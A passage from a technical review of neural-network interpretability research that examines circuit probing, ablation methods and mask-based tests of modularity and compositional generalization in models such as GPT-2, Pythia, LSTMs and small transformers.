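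To check that the model still worked after the ablation, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick compared its fifteen most likely next tokens before and after. For "The surgeons behind the dancer", "were" originally ranked third and "are" sixth. After the ablation, "were" fell to fifteenth, behind "was" and "is", and "are" dropped off the list. For "The book from the executives", "was" and "is" gave way to "were" and "are". Most of the other tokens were still plausible continuations, such as commas, "and", "who" and "in".

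In both examples, the predicted verbs shifted towards the distractor's number. With the circuit off, GPT-2 may make the verb agree with the nearest noun, which would fit a circuit that selects the subject over other nouns. Two prefixes are too few to establish this. Reporting accuracy separately for prefixes where the distractor matches the subject in number and those where it doesn't would settle the question.

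### Where number comes from

The layer 6 circuits bring a noun's number to the last token, but an earlier part of the model must determine that "keys" is plural. To find it, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick used prefixes like "the farmer near the parents" and trained masks at "parents" with that noun's number as the label. The agreement search uses the same token in this prefix but labels it singular, because the subject is "farmer". The two searches therefore differ only in the hypothesized variable.

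They then tested subject-verb agreement with the new circuit ablated. They had trained the masks only on distractors, but if the circuit extracts number from nouns in general, ablating it should also remove information about the subject's number. Ablating the circuit in the first MLP block of GPT-2 Small lowered agreement accuracy nearly to chance, while ablating random neurons had little effect. The nearest-neighbour score also reached its ceiling at that block.

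This is good evidence that the circuit affects more than the distractors, but weaker evidence that it specializes in number. An early MLP block transforms every word before most of the network processes it, so ablating the circuit could disrupt agreement by destroying the information later layers need to identify the noun at all. In GPT-2 Medium, even random ablations did more harm in the first MLP block than in the second. Yao and colleagues found that ablating the first MLP block of Pythia-1b, a model with about a billion weights, was "globally destructive" at the subject, and they left the block out of their agreement circuit. They suggest that it may construct the number feature, which later neurons and attention then pass along.

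### The missing agreement circuit in GPT-2 Medium

In GPT-2 Medium, ablating the attention circuit in layer 7 made the model worse at choosing reflexive pronouns, while ablating random neurons again did not. For subject-verb agreement, no ablation lowered accuracy substantially, though those at the attention blocks of layers 7 and 18 lowered it slightly. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick suggest that several blocks may compute the subject's number redundantly.

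Ablating the circuits in layers 7 and 18 together would test this directly, but the paper doesn't report that experiment. Circuit probing can't show that a computation is absent, so the result doesn't mean that GPT-2 Medium fails to compute the subject's number.

Linear probes don't reveal this difference, because they decode the subject's number equally well in GPT-2 Small, where ablation identifies one block, and in GPT-2 Medium, where it identifies none. The negative result in GPT-2 Medium is also some evidence for circuit probing. If ablating any learned mask were enough to ruin agreement, ablation in at least one of that model's 48 blocks should have caused a large drop.

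### What the random subnetworks rule out

The random sets control for the number of neurons removed but not for the circuit's other functions. They come from neurons the mask excluded, which may be less important to the model.

*Bigram Subnetworks* (Chang and Bergen, 2025) gives a clear example of how a general-purpose subnetwork can pass this control. Chang and Bergen trained masks over individual weights throughout frozen GPT-2 and Pythia models of up to about a billion weights, using the same continuous sparsification as circuit probing. The masks learned to reproduce bigram predictions, which guess the next word from the current word alone. In Pythia-1b, a subnetwork with 0.17% of the weights outside the embeddings matched the bigram predictions closely, with a correlation of 0.959 between the two sets of word-by-word losses.

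Ablating a bigram subnetwork made the models produce incoherent text that repeated one frequent token. Ablating a random subnetwork of the same size, with the same share of weights in each part of the model, had almost no effect. This control is stricter than the one in the GPT-2 experiments, which matched only the total number of neurons. But a researcher who measured only "is" against "are" would probably have found that ablating the bigram subnetwork disrupted agreement while ablating the random one did not, and could have concluded that the bigram subnetwork was an agreement circuit.

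The first MLP block holds more of the bigram subnetwork than any other block. This resembles the number-extraction result, which is a reason for caution but doesn't prove that the two circuits are the same. The layer 6 result seems more reliable, because the lists of next tokens show that GPT-2 still produced reasonable continuations in that case.

One way to test specificity would be to ablate the circuit and measure abilities that don't depend on number. The two layer 6 circuits could also be compared with each other. If each one specializes in its own construction, ablating the subject circuit should impair verb agreement more than reflexive agreement, and ablating the referent circuit should do the reverse. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick made this kind of comparison between tasks in their arithmetic experiments but don't report it for GPT-2.

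### Zeros, averages and untrained models

The circuit-probing ablations set weights to zero, which can remove more than the variable being studied. Suppose one input to a weight matrix is usually 5.1 for plural subjects and 4.9 for singular ones. Zeroing that input's column removes the difference of 0.2 that encodes grammatical number, but also the shared value of about 5, which the rest of the network may depend on. Mean ablation, which replaces the input with its average, would remove only the difference.

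The loss gives some protection because a large constant in the last matrix of a block pushes all the block's outputs in the same direction. This makes singular and plural harder to separate, so minimizing the loss encourages dropping the column. The protection is probably weaker for the query and key matrices, which affect the output only through where a head attends.

Mean ablation, which replaces an activation with its average, doesn't always do less damage than setting it to zero. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, compared these two methods with substituting activations from other inputs and a method of their own. Each of the four did the least damage in some models and settings. It is safer to check that a finding holds under more than one method, as *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* does. Zeroing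 the top 1% of units for a phenomenon lowered accuracy by 7.61 points on average, against 1.68 for random units, and mean ablation also produced larger drops than random. The drop from zeroing the top units varied widely between the seven models, from 20.91 points in Gemma to 0.76 in DeepSeek.

The GPT-2 experiments also did not include an untrained model. This matters most for number extraction, because the published examples reuse many of the same nouns, and a mask that learned to sort a small vocabulary into singular and plural might score well without finding a general rule. Chang and Bergen did run their search on untrained models. The masks reproduced bigram predictions less well than in trained models but were still concentrated in the first MLP block, and they did much better when the untrained model was given trained embeddings. Architecture and embeddings can therefore account for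 part of what a mask finds in early layers. They can't explain the drop in agreement after ablation, since an untrained GPT-2 has not learned agreement.

### Agreement in larger models

No published study appears to have used circuit probing on a pretrained language model larger than GPT-2 Medium. The bigram masks show that the optimization works with a billion weights, but their target was the output of a simple language model rather than an intermediate variable. Despite its similar name, *CircuitProbe* (Panuganti, 2026) describes an unrelated method, which predicts the groups of layers that would improve a model's reasoning if they were run twice.

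Yao and colleagues come closest to testing the agreement result at that scale, though with other tools. They ranked Pythia-1b's MLP neurons by estimated effect on the choice of verb, added a few by hand, and pruned those that made little difference. This left a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head, in layer 13 of 16. Ten of the neurons act at the subject, the head carries the subject's grammatical number to the last token, and eight neurons there influence the verb.

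Yao and colleagues measured the circuit's effect on the agreement gap, the average log ratio of the right verb's probability to the wrong verb's. In the intact model the gap was 3.48, so the right verb was typically about 32 times as likely as the wrong one. Replacing the circuit's activations with their averages reduced the gap to 0.76, a loss of (3.48 − 0.76)/3.48, or 78%. They also replaced the activations with those from the same sentence with a subject of the opposite number. The gap became −2.29, so the model preferred the verb that matched the substituted number. Changing the subject itself would have moved the gap to −3.48, so the swap achieved (3.48 + 2.29)/(3.48 + 3.48), or 83%, of the full effect.

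Circuit probing can't perform such a swap. The Pythia circuit also worked on sentences with relative clauses and on 80 natural examples from Wikipedia, where the swap achieved 82% of the full effect. But Yao and colleagues made several judgment calls in building it and don't claim it is complete. A second head, in layer 15, carries a weaker signal, and a parallel route like this could hide an agreement circuit from a search that ablates one block at a time.

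The same study gives a reason to doubt that layer 6 is special beyond this one copy of GPT-2 Small. Yao and colleagues followed Pythia-1b and ten training runs of a 410-million-weight Pythia from early in training to the end. All had learned agreement by step 2,000 of 143,000, and performance changed little afterwards, but none had the same three leading attention heads at the end as at step 2,000. In Pythia-1b, two heads in layer 15 contributed most to agreement early on, but the head in layer 13 later became the main contributor.

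## Do networks solve a compositional task with separate subroutines?

Circuit probing looks for one step of a computation at a time. Many tasks combine several steps, and a network that does such a task well may not carry out the steps separately. Suppose a network has to recognize pictures in which one shape is inside another and also touches it. It could check each condition separately and combine the results, or it could compare each picture with stored templates of what such pictures usually look like, without ever distinguishing "inside" from "touching".

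Both networks may give the same answers on ordinary test pictures, so we can't tell them apart by accuracy. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, call the first possibility structural compositionality, where a network breaks a task into subroutines, solves each with a modular subnetwork, and composes the solutions. They look for these subnetworks with learned masks, which they also used later in circuit probing.

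The definition leads to two tests. Let *N* be the trained network, *A* and *B* the two subroutines, and *S* the subnetwork that a mask selects for *A*. The subnetwork test checks whether *S* does better on *A* than on *B*. The removal test checks whether the rest of the network, *N* − *S*, does worse on *A* than on *B*. In the example, *A* is "inside" and *B* is "touching", and the two kinds of network should give different results.

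| What remains of the network | Separate subroutines | Stored templates |
|---|---|---|
| Only the "inside" subnetwork | Good at "inside", bad at "touching" | Similar on both |
| Everything except that subnetwork | Bad at "inside", good at "touching" | Similar on both |

The removal test depends less on the training objective than the other test does. Training a mask on "inside" problems rewards the subnetwork for solving them, and the size penalty encourages it to leave out weights that aren't needed for those problems, including weights for "touching". The training doesn't reward the weights outside the subnetwork for still solving "touching" problems.

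### Adding and multiplying

In an earlier paper, *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) used learned masks to study a similar question. They look for two properties they consider desirable in a compositional solution. Specialization means using different weights for different functions, and reuse means using the same weights whenever the same function is needed.

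Csordás and colleagues trained a network on a whole task, froze it, and learned a mask over its individual weights on part of the task, such as the addition problems. They argue that masking units is too coarse, because a unit may only pass information along for several computations that each use their own weights. Each weight starts with a 90% chance of staying on. Each training pass samples a 0 or 1 for every weight, and the gradient is computed as if that value were continuous. To set the penalty on mask size, they trained a mask on the whole task, raised the penalty until accuracy began to fall, and then lowered it until accuracy was adequate, for example above 95% of the original.

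Csordás and colleagues trained a single network to add or multiply two two-digit numbers modulo 100, with an extra input that selected the operation. They did this with a feedforward network, which passes its input through a series of layers once, and with an LSTM, a recurrent network that processes its input over several time steps. The table shows accuracy in percent, where chance is about 1%.

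| What remains | Feedforward: addition | Feedforward: multiplication | LSTM: addition | LSTM: multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Only the addition subnetwork | 100 | 0 | 100 | 3 |
| Only the multiplication subnetwork | 1 | 100 | 2 | 100 |
| All but the addition subnetwork | 13 | 69 | 2 | 6 |
| All but the multiplication subnetwork | 20 | 17 | 1 | 2 |

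Both networks pass the subnetwork test perfectly but mostly fail the removal test. The feedforward network keeps 69% of its multiplication performance after losing the addition weights, but the LSTM loses nearly all of its performance whichever subnetwork is removed. So a mask can isolate a subnetwork that performs only one function even when the network's two functions depend on many of the same weights, and running only the subnetwork test would overstate how separate those functions are.

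The shared weights were mostly in the input and output layers, perhaps because the network selects the operation there. Given a multiplication problem, the feedforward network's addition subnetwork tended to add the numbers anyway. The LSTM's subnetworks tended to give answers that were neither the sum nor the product, which Csordás and colleagues take as a sign that the LSTM intertwines the two operations more.

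Csordás and colleagues also measured overlap directly, in two ways. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of shared weights by the number that either subnetwork uses. Intersection over minimum divides the same number by the size of the smaller subnetwork. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition, so even if every addition weight also served multiplication, the IoU would be only 1/3.8, or 26%, while the intersection over minimum would be 100%. The amount of sharing also changed with the size of the network. For reasons like these, they rely on overlap as little as possible and prefer to measure the drop in accuracy after removing weights.

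### The same sum, learned twice

To test reuse, Csordás and colleagues trained a network to compute *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*, again modulo 100, with separate input and output units for each pair. One adder could compute both sums if the network could send each pair through it. They fed the feedforward network one pair at a time because it could not otherwise use the same weights for both.

The networks learned addition separately for each pair of numbers. In the feedforward network, removing the first pair's subnetwork lowered accuracy on that pair to 20% and left the second pair at 94%. In the LSTM, the figures were 2% and 100%. Showing the LSTM one pair at a time made no difference.

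These networks pass both tests of structural compositionality far more clearly than the networks that added and multiplied. But their two subnetworks compute the same function, so having separate ones is a sign of redundancy. The removal test therefore can't show on its own that a network has divided a task sensibly, because it also matters what the two parts are. In this case, the separate inputs and outputs were probably enough to keep the subnetworks apart.

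Csordás and colleagues checked that their masks could detect reuse when it existed. They copied the input and output weights of one pair over those of the other, which made the pairs indistinguishable to the hidden layers. The masks then showed almost perfect sharing in those layers. They also trained pairs of masks on the same two-class image problems, and the masks in each pair had an average IoU of 93%. These masks were much more stable than the attention heads that Choenni and colleagues found in multilingual BERT, although the models and tasks are different.

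The result of the removal test depended on which layers lost weights. When Csordás and colleagues removed one sum's weights from the hidden layers only, leaving the input and output layers complete, the network still scored around 90% on both sums. They suggest that the network contains an ensemble of subnetworks that can each solve the problem. If so, the mask finds one of these subnetworks, and a network with a perfectly separate subroutine could fail the removal test because another subnetwork can still compute the sum.

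Reuse was also rare when the training favoured it. Csordás and colleagues trained a network on eleven versions of a digit-recognition task, each with the pixels shuffled in its own fixed way. They gave every version a new first layer, which could undo the shuffling and let the later layers do the same work each time. The expected sharing was therefore 100%, but the versions shared less than 20% of the weights while the network had free capacity. Sharing rose only when the free weights ran out, or when the researchers set the masks' starting probabilities to favour weights already in use.

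Their explanation is that an ordinary network has no separate mechanism for routing data. To reuse an adder, a network has to bring each pair of numbers to it in the same format and send each result to the right place. The same weights move and transform the data, and Csordás and colleagues find that networks have difficulty learning to move data without changing its format. Attention moves data between positions but doesn't fully solve the problem. A transformer could use one multiplier for both products in *a* × *b* + *c* × *d*, since both can happen in the same layer. But in *a* × *b* × *c*, the second multiplication needs the result of the first, so it has to happen in a later layer with other weights.

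### Commands and mathematics problems

The arithmetic networks use separate weights for different operations. Csordás and colleagues asked whether a network uses the same weights for different cases of the same rule. They used SCAN, a dataset of simple commands that the network must translate into actions, such as "jump twice" into "JUMP JUMP". In one split of the data, the training set contains "jump" only on its own, and the test set contains it in combinations. Networks trained on this split usually do badly on the test set.

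A network might fail there because it never learned the rule for "twice". It might also have learned the rule but not that it applies to "jump" as it does to "walk" and "run". To rule out the second as the only explanation, Csordás and colleagues trained an LSTM and a transformer on a random mixture of all the commands, so the training data included "jump" in combinations. They froze the weights, trained a mask on the restricted training set, and ran the remaining subnetwork on the held-out combinations. If one set of weights handled "twice" for every verb, the mask should keep those weights, because the restricted set contains "twice" with other verbs.

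Accuracy on the held-out combinations fell sharply. In the LSTM, the mask had removed almost half of the output-layer weights for the action "jump". Csordás and colleagues conclude that the network has weights specific to particular combinations and assembles patterns instead of applying reusable rules.

This is evidence for templates, but a milder reading is possible. Training a mask with a size penalty favors the smallest subnetwork that solves the training problems. Recognizing "jump" on its own is easier than recognizing it after "turn left twice and", so the mask could discard output weights that increase the network's certainty about "jump" in longer commands, even if the rule for "twice" were the same for every verb. The subnetworks also kept some of the general ability, since they did significantly better on the held-out combinations than networks trained from scratch on the restricted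 set, though those networks had never seen the combinations.

Csordás and colleagues found the same effect in transformers trained on five kinds of school mathematics problem, including sorting numbers, differentiation and linear equations. They trained each network on easy, medium and hard problems, learned a mask on the easy ones, and tested the masked network on the hard ones. Accuracy fell on all five kinds. The hard problems follow the same rules as the easy ones, so the drop suggests that the network uses some weights only for hard problems. The size of the effect is unclear, because the hard set may include some easy problems, which the subnetwork could still solve.

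Image classifiers showed similar specialization. A mask trained on nine of the ten classes in the CIFAR10 image dataset barely reduced accuracy on those nine, but accuracy on the missing class fell by 40 to 60% in a small convolutional network and by almost 100% in the 110-layer ResNet-110. Without the weights specific to their class, airplanes were misclassified as birds or ships, which also often appear against a blue background.

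All these results use masks over single weights, which have the most freedom to create a new function. To check for this, Csordás and colleagues applied the learned masks to about half of each network's layers and left the other half complete. Accuracy mostly fell only slightly, so the masked layers still worked with the unmasked ones. The exception was a very large feedforward network on the double sum when its early layers were masked. They also argue that masks on random networks do worse as tasks get harder, but the edge-popup result on ImageNet has since weakened that argument. Their better argument is that each mask trains on examples the network already solves, so the easiest way to score well is to keep the weights that solve them.

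### Inside and touching

Csordás and colleagues usually split a dataset and compared the weights for its parts. Lepori and colleagues instead started from a single rule with two conditions and asked whether the network checks them separately. In their odd-one-out problems, a network sees four items and has to pick the one that breaks a rule the other three follow, so guessing gives 25% accuracy.

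In the Inside-Contact task, the items are pictures of shapes, and there are four kinds of picture.

| | Shapes touch | Shapes don't touch |
|---|---|---|
| **One shape inside the other** | Follows the rule | Breaks it |
| **Neither shape inside the other** | Breaks it | Breaks it |

A network that learned the combined rule might have separate subroutines for "inside" and "touching", or it might only have a template for the top left box. To find the weights for "inside", Lepori and colleagues freeze the network and train a mask on problems where "inside" identifies the odd picture and "touching" gives no clue. They test the resulting subnetwork on "inside" problems and on "touching" problems, then remove it and test the rest of the network on both. They repeat the procedure for "touching". They train the masks with continuous sparsification, as circuit probing does.

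Another vision task, Number-Contact, pairs contact with the number of shapes. The language tasks test subject-verb agreement and reflexive pronoun agreement, as the later GPT-2 experiments do. A rule such as "the subject and the verb are both singular" also has two conditions that a network could check separately.

The vision networks are ResNet50 and Wide ResNet50, both convolutional image classifiers, and the language model is BERT-Small. Lepori and colleagues also tried a vision transformer (ViT) but excluded it because it failed to learn the tasks, which left no solution to analyze. The vision results therefore come only from convolutional networks. For each remaining setup, they trained three networks and learned three masks per subroutine on each. These nine masks are less informative than nine independent results because masks on the same network tend to agree.

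Lepori and colleagues conclude that models often solve subroutines with modular subnetworks, and that one can remove a subnetwork while the others keep working. The pattern varied between tasks and architectures, and some of the networks had not learned their tasks well. One of the three ResNet50s reached only 75.9% accuracy on Inside-Contact, and two of the pretrained BERTs reached 65.5% and 63.5% on the singular version of the pronoun task. These scores are far above chance, but a network that gets a third of the problems wrong may not be applying the full rule, so its subnetworks are weaker evidence of how a network solves the task.

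### The control on random models

The same masks might find separable subnetworks in any large network, so Lepori and colleagues compared their results with those from random models. Most of the patterns they plot differ significantly from the random ones. Three ablation results, all from ResNet50, do not: those for "inside" and "touching" in the Inside-Contact task, and for number in the Number-Contact task.

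This weakens the most natural example in the paper. For ResNet50 on Inside-Contact, removing either subnetwork gave a result that a random model could also have given, so the test provides no reliable evidence that this network checks the two conditions separately. The poorly trained ResNet50 may be partly responsible, since it adds noise to a group of only three. With so few networks, a non-significant difference also doesn't show that the subroutines are absent. The evidence for structural compositionality therefore has to come from the other tasks and models, where the trained networks differ from the random ones.

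Lepori and colleagues chose the mask settings that maximized the compositionality score, which calls for more caution. Settings affect the size of the subnetwork the search finds, so the two conditions will often look more separate at some settings than at others, and choosing the highest-scoring settings favors those where they look most separate. This choice also makes the removal test less independent, because the researchers keep the settings whose masks spare the other subroutine, even though no mask is trained to do so. A random-model control corrects for this if the search over settings is equally thorough on the random models. Csordás and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing the penalty based on accuracy on the whole task, before they knew how separate its parts would look.

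Lepori and colleagues also compare how much their subnetworks overlap. As the addition and multiplication example showed, the overlap depends on the subnetworks' sizes, so it can't replace the accuracy tests.

### What pretraining changed

Lepori and colleagues compared pretrained networks with networks trained only on the odd-one-out tasks. Pretraining made subnetworks more consistently modular in BERT-Small but not in the vision networks.

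The pretraining data could explain this. A model that predicts missing words in ordinary text is trained on singular and plural nouns in every kind of sentence, so a reusable way of determining number would help it almost everywhere. A model trained on photographs would benefit less from representing whether one abstract shape is inside another. This is a guess, and other differences between the language and vision models, such as architecture, could produce the same result. Pretraining also didn't guarantee a good solution, as shown by the pretrained BERTs that did poorly on the singular pronoun task.

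If the guess is right, we shouldn't expect a general answer to whether networks decompose tasks. *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization* (2025) describes earlier work consistent with this, in which the scale of a transformer's initial weights was critical to whether it memorized a compositional task or solved it by rules. The same architecture trained on the same problems could therefore learn either templates or subroutines.

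### Separate parts and reused parts

The two studies measured different things, so their results are compatible even though their conclusions seem to disagree. Csordás and colleagues conclude that networks fail to learn modular, compositional algorithms, while Lepori and colleagues suggest that networks may learn compositionality without special symbolic mechanisms.

Lepori and colleagues asked whether two different conditions in one rule have separate weights. This is specialization, which Csordás and colleagues also found, at least to a degree. Csordás and colleagues did not find reuse, and Lepori and colleagues' odd-one-out tasks don't test for it. A network could have separate subnetworks for "inside" and "touching" but use one "inside" subnetwork for large shapes and another for small ones. It would still pass both of Lepori and colleagues' tests if the mask's training problems included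 both sizes, because the mask would keep both "inside" subnetworks.

Conversely, a network that reused one detector in several tasks could fail the removal test, because removing the detector would harm all those tasks. Csordás and colleagues note in a footnote that a compositional solution may not reuse a module, and that weights can serve several purposes without forming a compositional solution.

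Reuse matters more for systematic generalization, the ability to apply known rules to new combinations. A network that learns "twice" separately for "walk" and "run" has no general "twice" subroutine to apply to "jump". The structural compositionality that *Break It Down* measures therefore doesn't predict whether a network will handle new combinations. One could run both kinds of test on the same network by training the "inside" mask only on pictures of large shapes and testing it on small ones.

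### Combining circuits for simple operations

If networks build complex abilities out of simpler ones, the subnetwork for a complex operation should contain the subnetworks for its parts, and combining two subnetworks might produce a new ability. *Circuit Compositions* (Mondorf, Wold and Plank, 2024) tested both ideas on a transformer with about 58 million weights that learned ten operations on strings of symbols. Six of the operations take one string, and the table shows what they do to A B C.

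| Operation | Output |
|---|---|
| Copy | A B C |
| Echo | A B C C |
| Repeat | A B C A B C |
| Reverse | C B A |
| Swap | C B A |
| Shift | B C A |

Swap exchanges only the first and last symbols, so it differs from reverse on strings of four or more symbols. The other four operations take two strings and either join them, in one order or the other, or delete one. The trained model exceeds 95% accuracy on each of the first six operations and scores between 83% and 99% on the other four.

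Mondorf and colleagues learned one mask per operation with continuous sparsification. They masked the outputs of the attention and feed-forward (MLP) blocks instead of the weights, and replaced each switched-off value with its average over examples of the operation. They trained the masks to match the full model's output, as in Conmy and colleagues' version of subnetwork probing. To check the method, they compiled short programs for four of the operations into transformers, so they knew which parts carried out each operation. The masks recovered every neuron correctly.

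The circuits for echo, repeat and swap could also copy, which makes sense because each of these operations includes some copying. The copy circuit could not do the other operations. It was the smallest of the ten and was largely contained in the others. On swap inputs, the copy circuit mostly kept copying. Its match to the full model's behaviour scored 0.64 out of 1 over all the output symbols, because most symbols are the same in both operations, but only 0.01 on the symbols that differ.

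Some of the overlap between circuits would occur by chance. The largest circuit keeps 39% of the units, and two random sets of that size would have an IoU of about 0.24. Smaller random sets would overlap less. Most pairs of circuits have an IoU between 0.20 and 0.30, so the typical pair may share somewhat more units than expected by chance, though not many more if the circuits are large. The circuits for reverse, swap and shift overlap more, with IoU values of 0.36 to 0.42. About 60% of the smaller circuit in each of these pairs lies inside the larger one, while at most 39% would be expected for random sets. Yet these three circuits did worse on one another's tasks than several pairs with less overlap, so circuits that share units may not share a function.

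Mondorf and colleagues then combined circuits by keeping every unit that belonged to either one. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Circuits combined | Tested on | First alone | Second alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat and reverse | Echo | Can't solve it | Can't solve it | 78 |
| Swap and reverse | Shift | Lower than 33 | Lower than 33 | 33 |
| Repeat and reverse | Copy | 90 | 0 | 80 |
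| Swap and reverse | Reverse | 27 | 96 | 45 |

The first row is the strongest result, since the combined circuit does something that neither part does. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that adding the reverse units shifts the repeat circuit's activations towards something that works as echo, while making the circuit somewhat worse at repeating. They describe the result as a sign of "some degree of modularity".

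The combined circuit's ability to echo may have a simpler explanation. The full model can already echo, and the input still contains the instruction to do so. Adding the reverse units to the repeat circuit restores part of the full model, possibly including units from the model's own echo circuit. If so, the combined circuit can echo because it contains more of a network that echoes, rather than because repeating and reversing combine into echoing. Adding the same number of randomly chosen units to the repeat circuit would help separate these explanations, as would checking how much of the echo circuit the combined circuit contains.

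The last row is evidence against treating circuits as interchangeable parts. Adding the swap units reduced the reverse circuit's accuracy from 96% to 45%. The full model contains the units of both circuits and reverses strings with more than 95% accuracy, so the two sets of units aren't incompatible. The loss may come from the units outside the combination, which Mondorf and colleagues hold at their averages for the first of the two operations. Those averages may be wrong for reversing. Mondorf and colleagues also find that setting the units outside a circuit to zero rather than to their averages changes which units the search selects, even when the resulting circuits work well.

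Taking the union of two masks also differs from composing two functions. To repeat a string and then reverse it, the model must apply the second operation to the output of the first, whereas a union switches on both sets of units at once. The model's training data does include nested operations, so one could apply the removal test to composition itself by removing the reverse circuit and checking whether the model fails on "repeat, then reverse" but still succeeds on "repeat, then shift". However, reverse and shift share units, which suggests that the removal would also hurt performance on the second task.

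## Does a model that fails to generalize contain a subnetwork that succeeds?

Csordás and colleagues trained masks on part of a task and found that the masked networks got worse at the combinations the masks had not seen. Other researchers have started with a network that fails on new combinations of familiar parts, trained a mask on those combinations, and tested whether the remaining weights can handle them. If they can, the network may have learned the general rule without relying on it, or the mask may have learned the rule from its own training examples.

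### A familiar phrase in a new place

Compositional generalization is the ability to understand new expressions built from known words and structures. Kumon and Yanaka tested it with phrases such as "on the table". In their training sentences, these phrases modify only direct objects, as in "The child broke a cup on the table". In the generalization sentences, they modify indirect objects ("The friend gave the girl in the room a hat") or subjects ("The friend in the room broke a cup").

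The model was a small encoder-decoder transformer, with three layers to read the input and three to write the output. Kumon and Yanaka trained it on 80,000 sentences. They trained it from scratch because a pretrained model's training data would already have included the supposedly new structures. The two tasks were English-to-Japanese translation and semantic parsing, which turns a sentence into a logical formula. An answer counted only if it was exactly right.

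They then froze the model and applied subnetwork probing, with a separate mask for each task and structure. They expected to find subnetworks that generalize because earlier work had reported them, including *Compositional Cores* by Hu, Shi and Linzen (2024) for compositional generalization. They trained each mask on one part of the generalization sentences and tested it on the other. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

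| Task | Phrase modifies | Full model | Subnetwork | Subnetwork on ordinary test sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Indirect object | 47.0 | 91.4 | 99.8 |
| Translation | Subject | 0.0 | 57.0 | 96.5 |
| Semantic parsing | Indirect object | 55.3 | 91.2 | 94.3 |
| Semantic parsing | Subject | 0.1 | 12.4 | 98.3 |

The 57.0 for subjects is a rough figure, with a spread of 18.8 points across the three runs. Kumon and Yanaka point out that subjects are harder because the training sentences never have such a phrase near the beginning. Similarly, Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts, in *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks*, trace the large differences in model performance between tasks in COGS, a semantic parsing benchmark, to properties of the tasks themselves. A low score on subjects may therefore partly reflect what the training sentences leave open.

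### What the mask saw

Kumon and Yanaka take the results as a sign that some part of the trained model implements an algorithm that solves the generalization tasks. But the masks were trained on correct answers for the structures the model had never seen. The held-out sentences have the same structures, so a high score on them shows that the mask did not just memorize sentences, but not that the subnetwork can extend a rule to an unseen structure, which is the test the full model failed. Training a mask on indirect objects and testing it on subjects would come closer to that test, but they don't report those scores.

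Kumon and Yanaka cite Cao and colleagues for the claim that a mask learns little of the task by itself, but that evidence comes from masks over neurons, not single weights. Kumon and Yanaka's own masks kept between about 50% and 71% of the weights in each layer. Encoding a mask that keeps 60% of the weights takes at least 0.97 bits per weight, and the maximum is 1, so these masks used nearly all of their capacity. The fractions kept are also in or near the range where masks worked best on image classifiers with random weights.

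The paper reports no results for an untrained model. I expect one would score close to zero, because the mask would have to build a whole translation system, with a vocabulary of 767 English words, out of random weights. A low score would rule out little. A more useful control would be a model trained on the same sentences without any phrases like "on the table". It would have learned the words and the basic word order but would have no rule about such phrases to extend. If a mask trained on the indirect-object sentences still reached 90%, the mask would be supplying the rule. Another control would keep the model and change the answers, so that "in the room" always described the hat instead of the girl. If a mask learned this false rule equally well, its success on the true rule would tell us little about what the model had learned.

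Some results are evidence against the idea that the mask taught the model everything. The full model already gets about half of the indirect-object sentences right, so the mask may only have removed weights that interfered. The same procedure reached just 12.4% on subjects in semantic parsing, so masking weights can't produce every rule.

The strongest evidence comes from masks that Kumon and Yanaka trained on earlier checkpoints. The translation model learned the ordinary test sentences quickly, and its accuracy on indirect objects improved only slightly after that, but the accuracy of its subnetworks kept rising through all 500 epochs. The search was the same each time, so the improvement must come from changes in the weights. The model may have been gradually learning a rule, or its weights may only have become easier for a mask to adapt. In semantic parsing, the full model and the subnetwork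 improved more nearly together.

The translation result for subjects has less support. The full model gets none of these sentences right, so its behaviour doesn't suggest a hidden ability, and the subnetwork's score varies widely between runs.

### Erasing the syntax

Kumon and Yanaka also asked how the subnetworks get their answers. They erased information about either constituency (where each phrase begins and ends) or dependency (which grammatical relation each word has). They used LEACE, the erasure method from the arithmetic experiments, at every layer in turn so that later layers could not recover the erased information. Erasing all the constituency or all the dependency information reduced the subnetworks' accuracy on the new structures almost to zero, except for dependency in translation.

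Kumon and Yanaka then erased only the information about phrases that modify indirect objects. In "The friend gave the girl in the room a hat", this covers the boundaries of "in the room" and of "the girl in the room". If the subnetwork worked out the sentence from its structure, it would need those boundaries, and its accuracy should have fallen to zero. Accuracy fell by much less than when they erased all constituency information. They conclude that the subnetwork relies partly on syntax and partly on a non-compositional solution. They use "non-compositional" for any solution that doesn't use these syntactic features, so the experiment doesn't show what the other solution is.

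The conclusion depends on how completely the erasure worked. Kumon and Yanaka trained linear probes on the erased activations, which almost always failed to label a whole sentence correctly. They infer that any non-linear traces are negligible, but LEACE is designed to defeat linear probes, so a linear probe can't detect such traces. Their better argument is that erasing all constituency ruins the subnetwork, so most of the syntax it uses must be stored linearly. General damage doesn't seem to explain the drop, because a probe that translates single words fell only from 87.9% to 83.8% after the same erasure in the indirect-object subnetwork.

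They report that erasing syntax did less harm in semantic parsing than in translation, but conclude that the parsing models relied on syntax more. Less harm would suggest the opposite, so one of the two statements is probably a mistake.

For subjects, erasing the information about phrases that modify subjects reduced accuracy almost as much as erasing all constituency. Erasing the information about phrases that modify direct objects raised accuracy considerably, especially in semantic parsing. Kumon and Yanaka suggest that the subnetwork had overfitted to direct objects, the only position where modifiers appeared in the training sentences. The increase is useful evidence that some ability was hidden, because the erasure uses only grammatical labels and so can't teach the model any correct answers. But the mask was trained on correct answers, so the same test on the full model would be cleaner.

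Kumon and Yanaka repeated the erasures on subnetworks from different stages of training. In translation, accuracy with the erasures applied stayed mostly constant after epoch 200, while the intact subnetwork continued to improve. They infer that the model learned the non-compositional solution early and the syntactic one gradually.

They also made the task easier by adding training sentences in which a relative clause, such as "who sang", modifies an indirect object. The full model's accuracy on indirect objects improved by about 40% (apparently percentage points). When they erased the information about phrases on indirect objects, accuracy improved only slightly, so most of the gain depended on the right syntactic features. A few informative training sentences thus helped the full model about as much as the mask did, and produced a more compositional solution.

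### Two rules in one network

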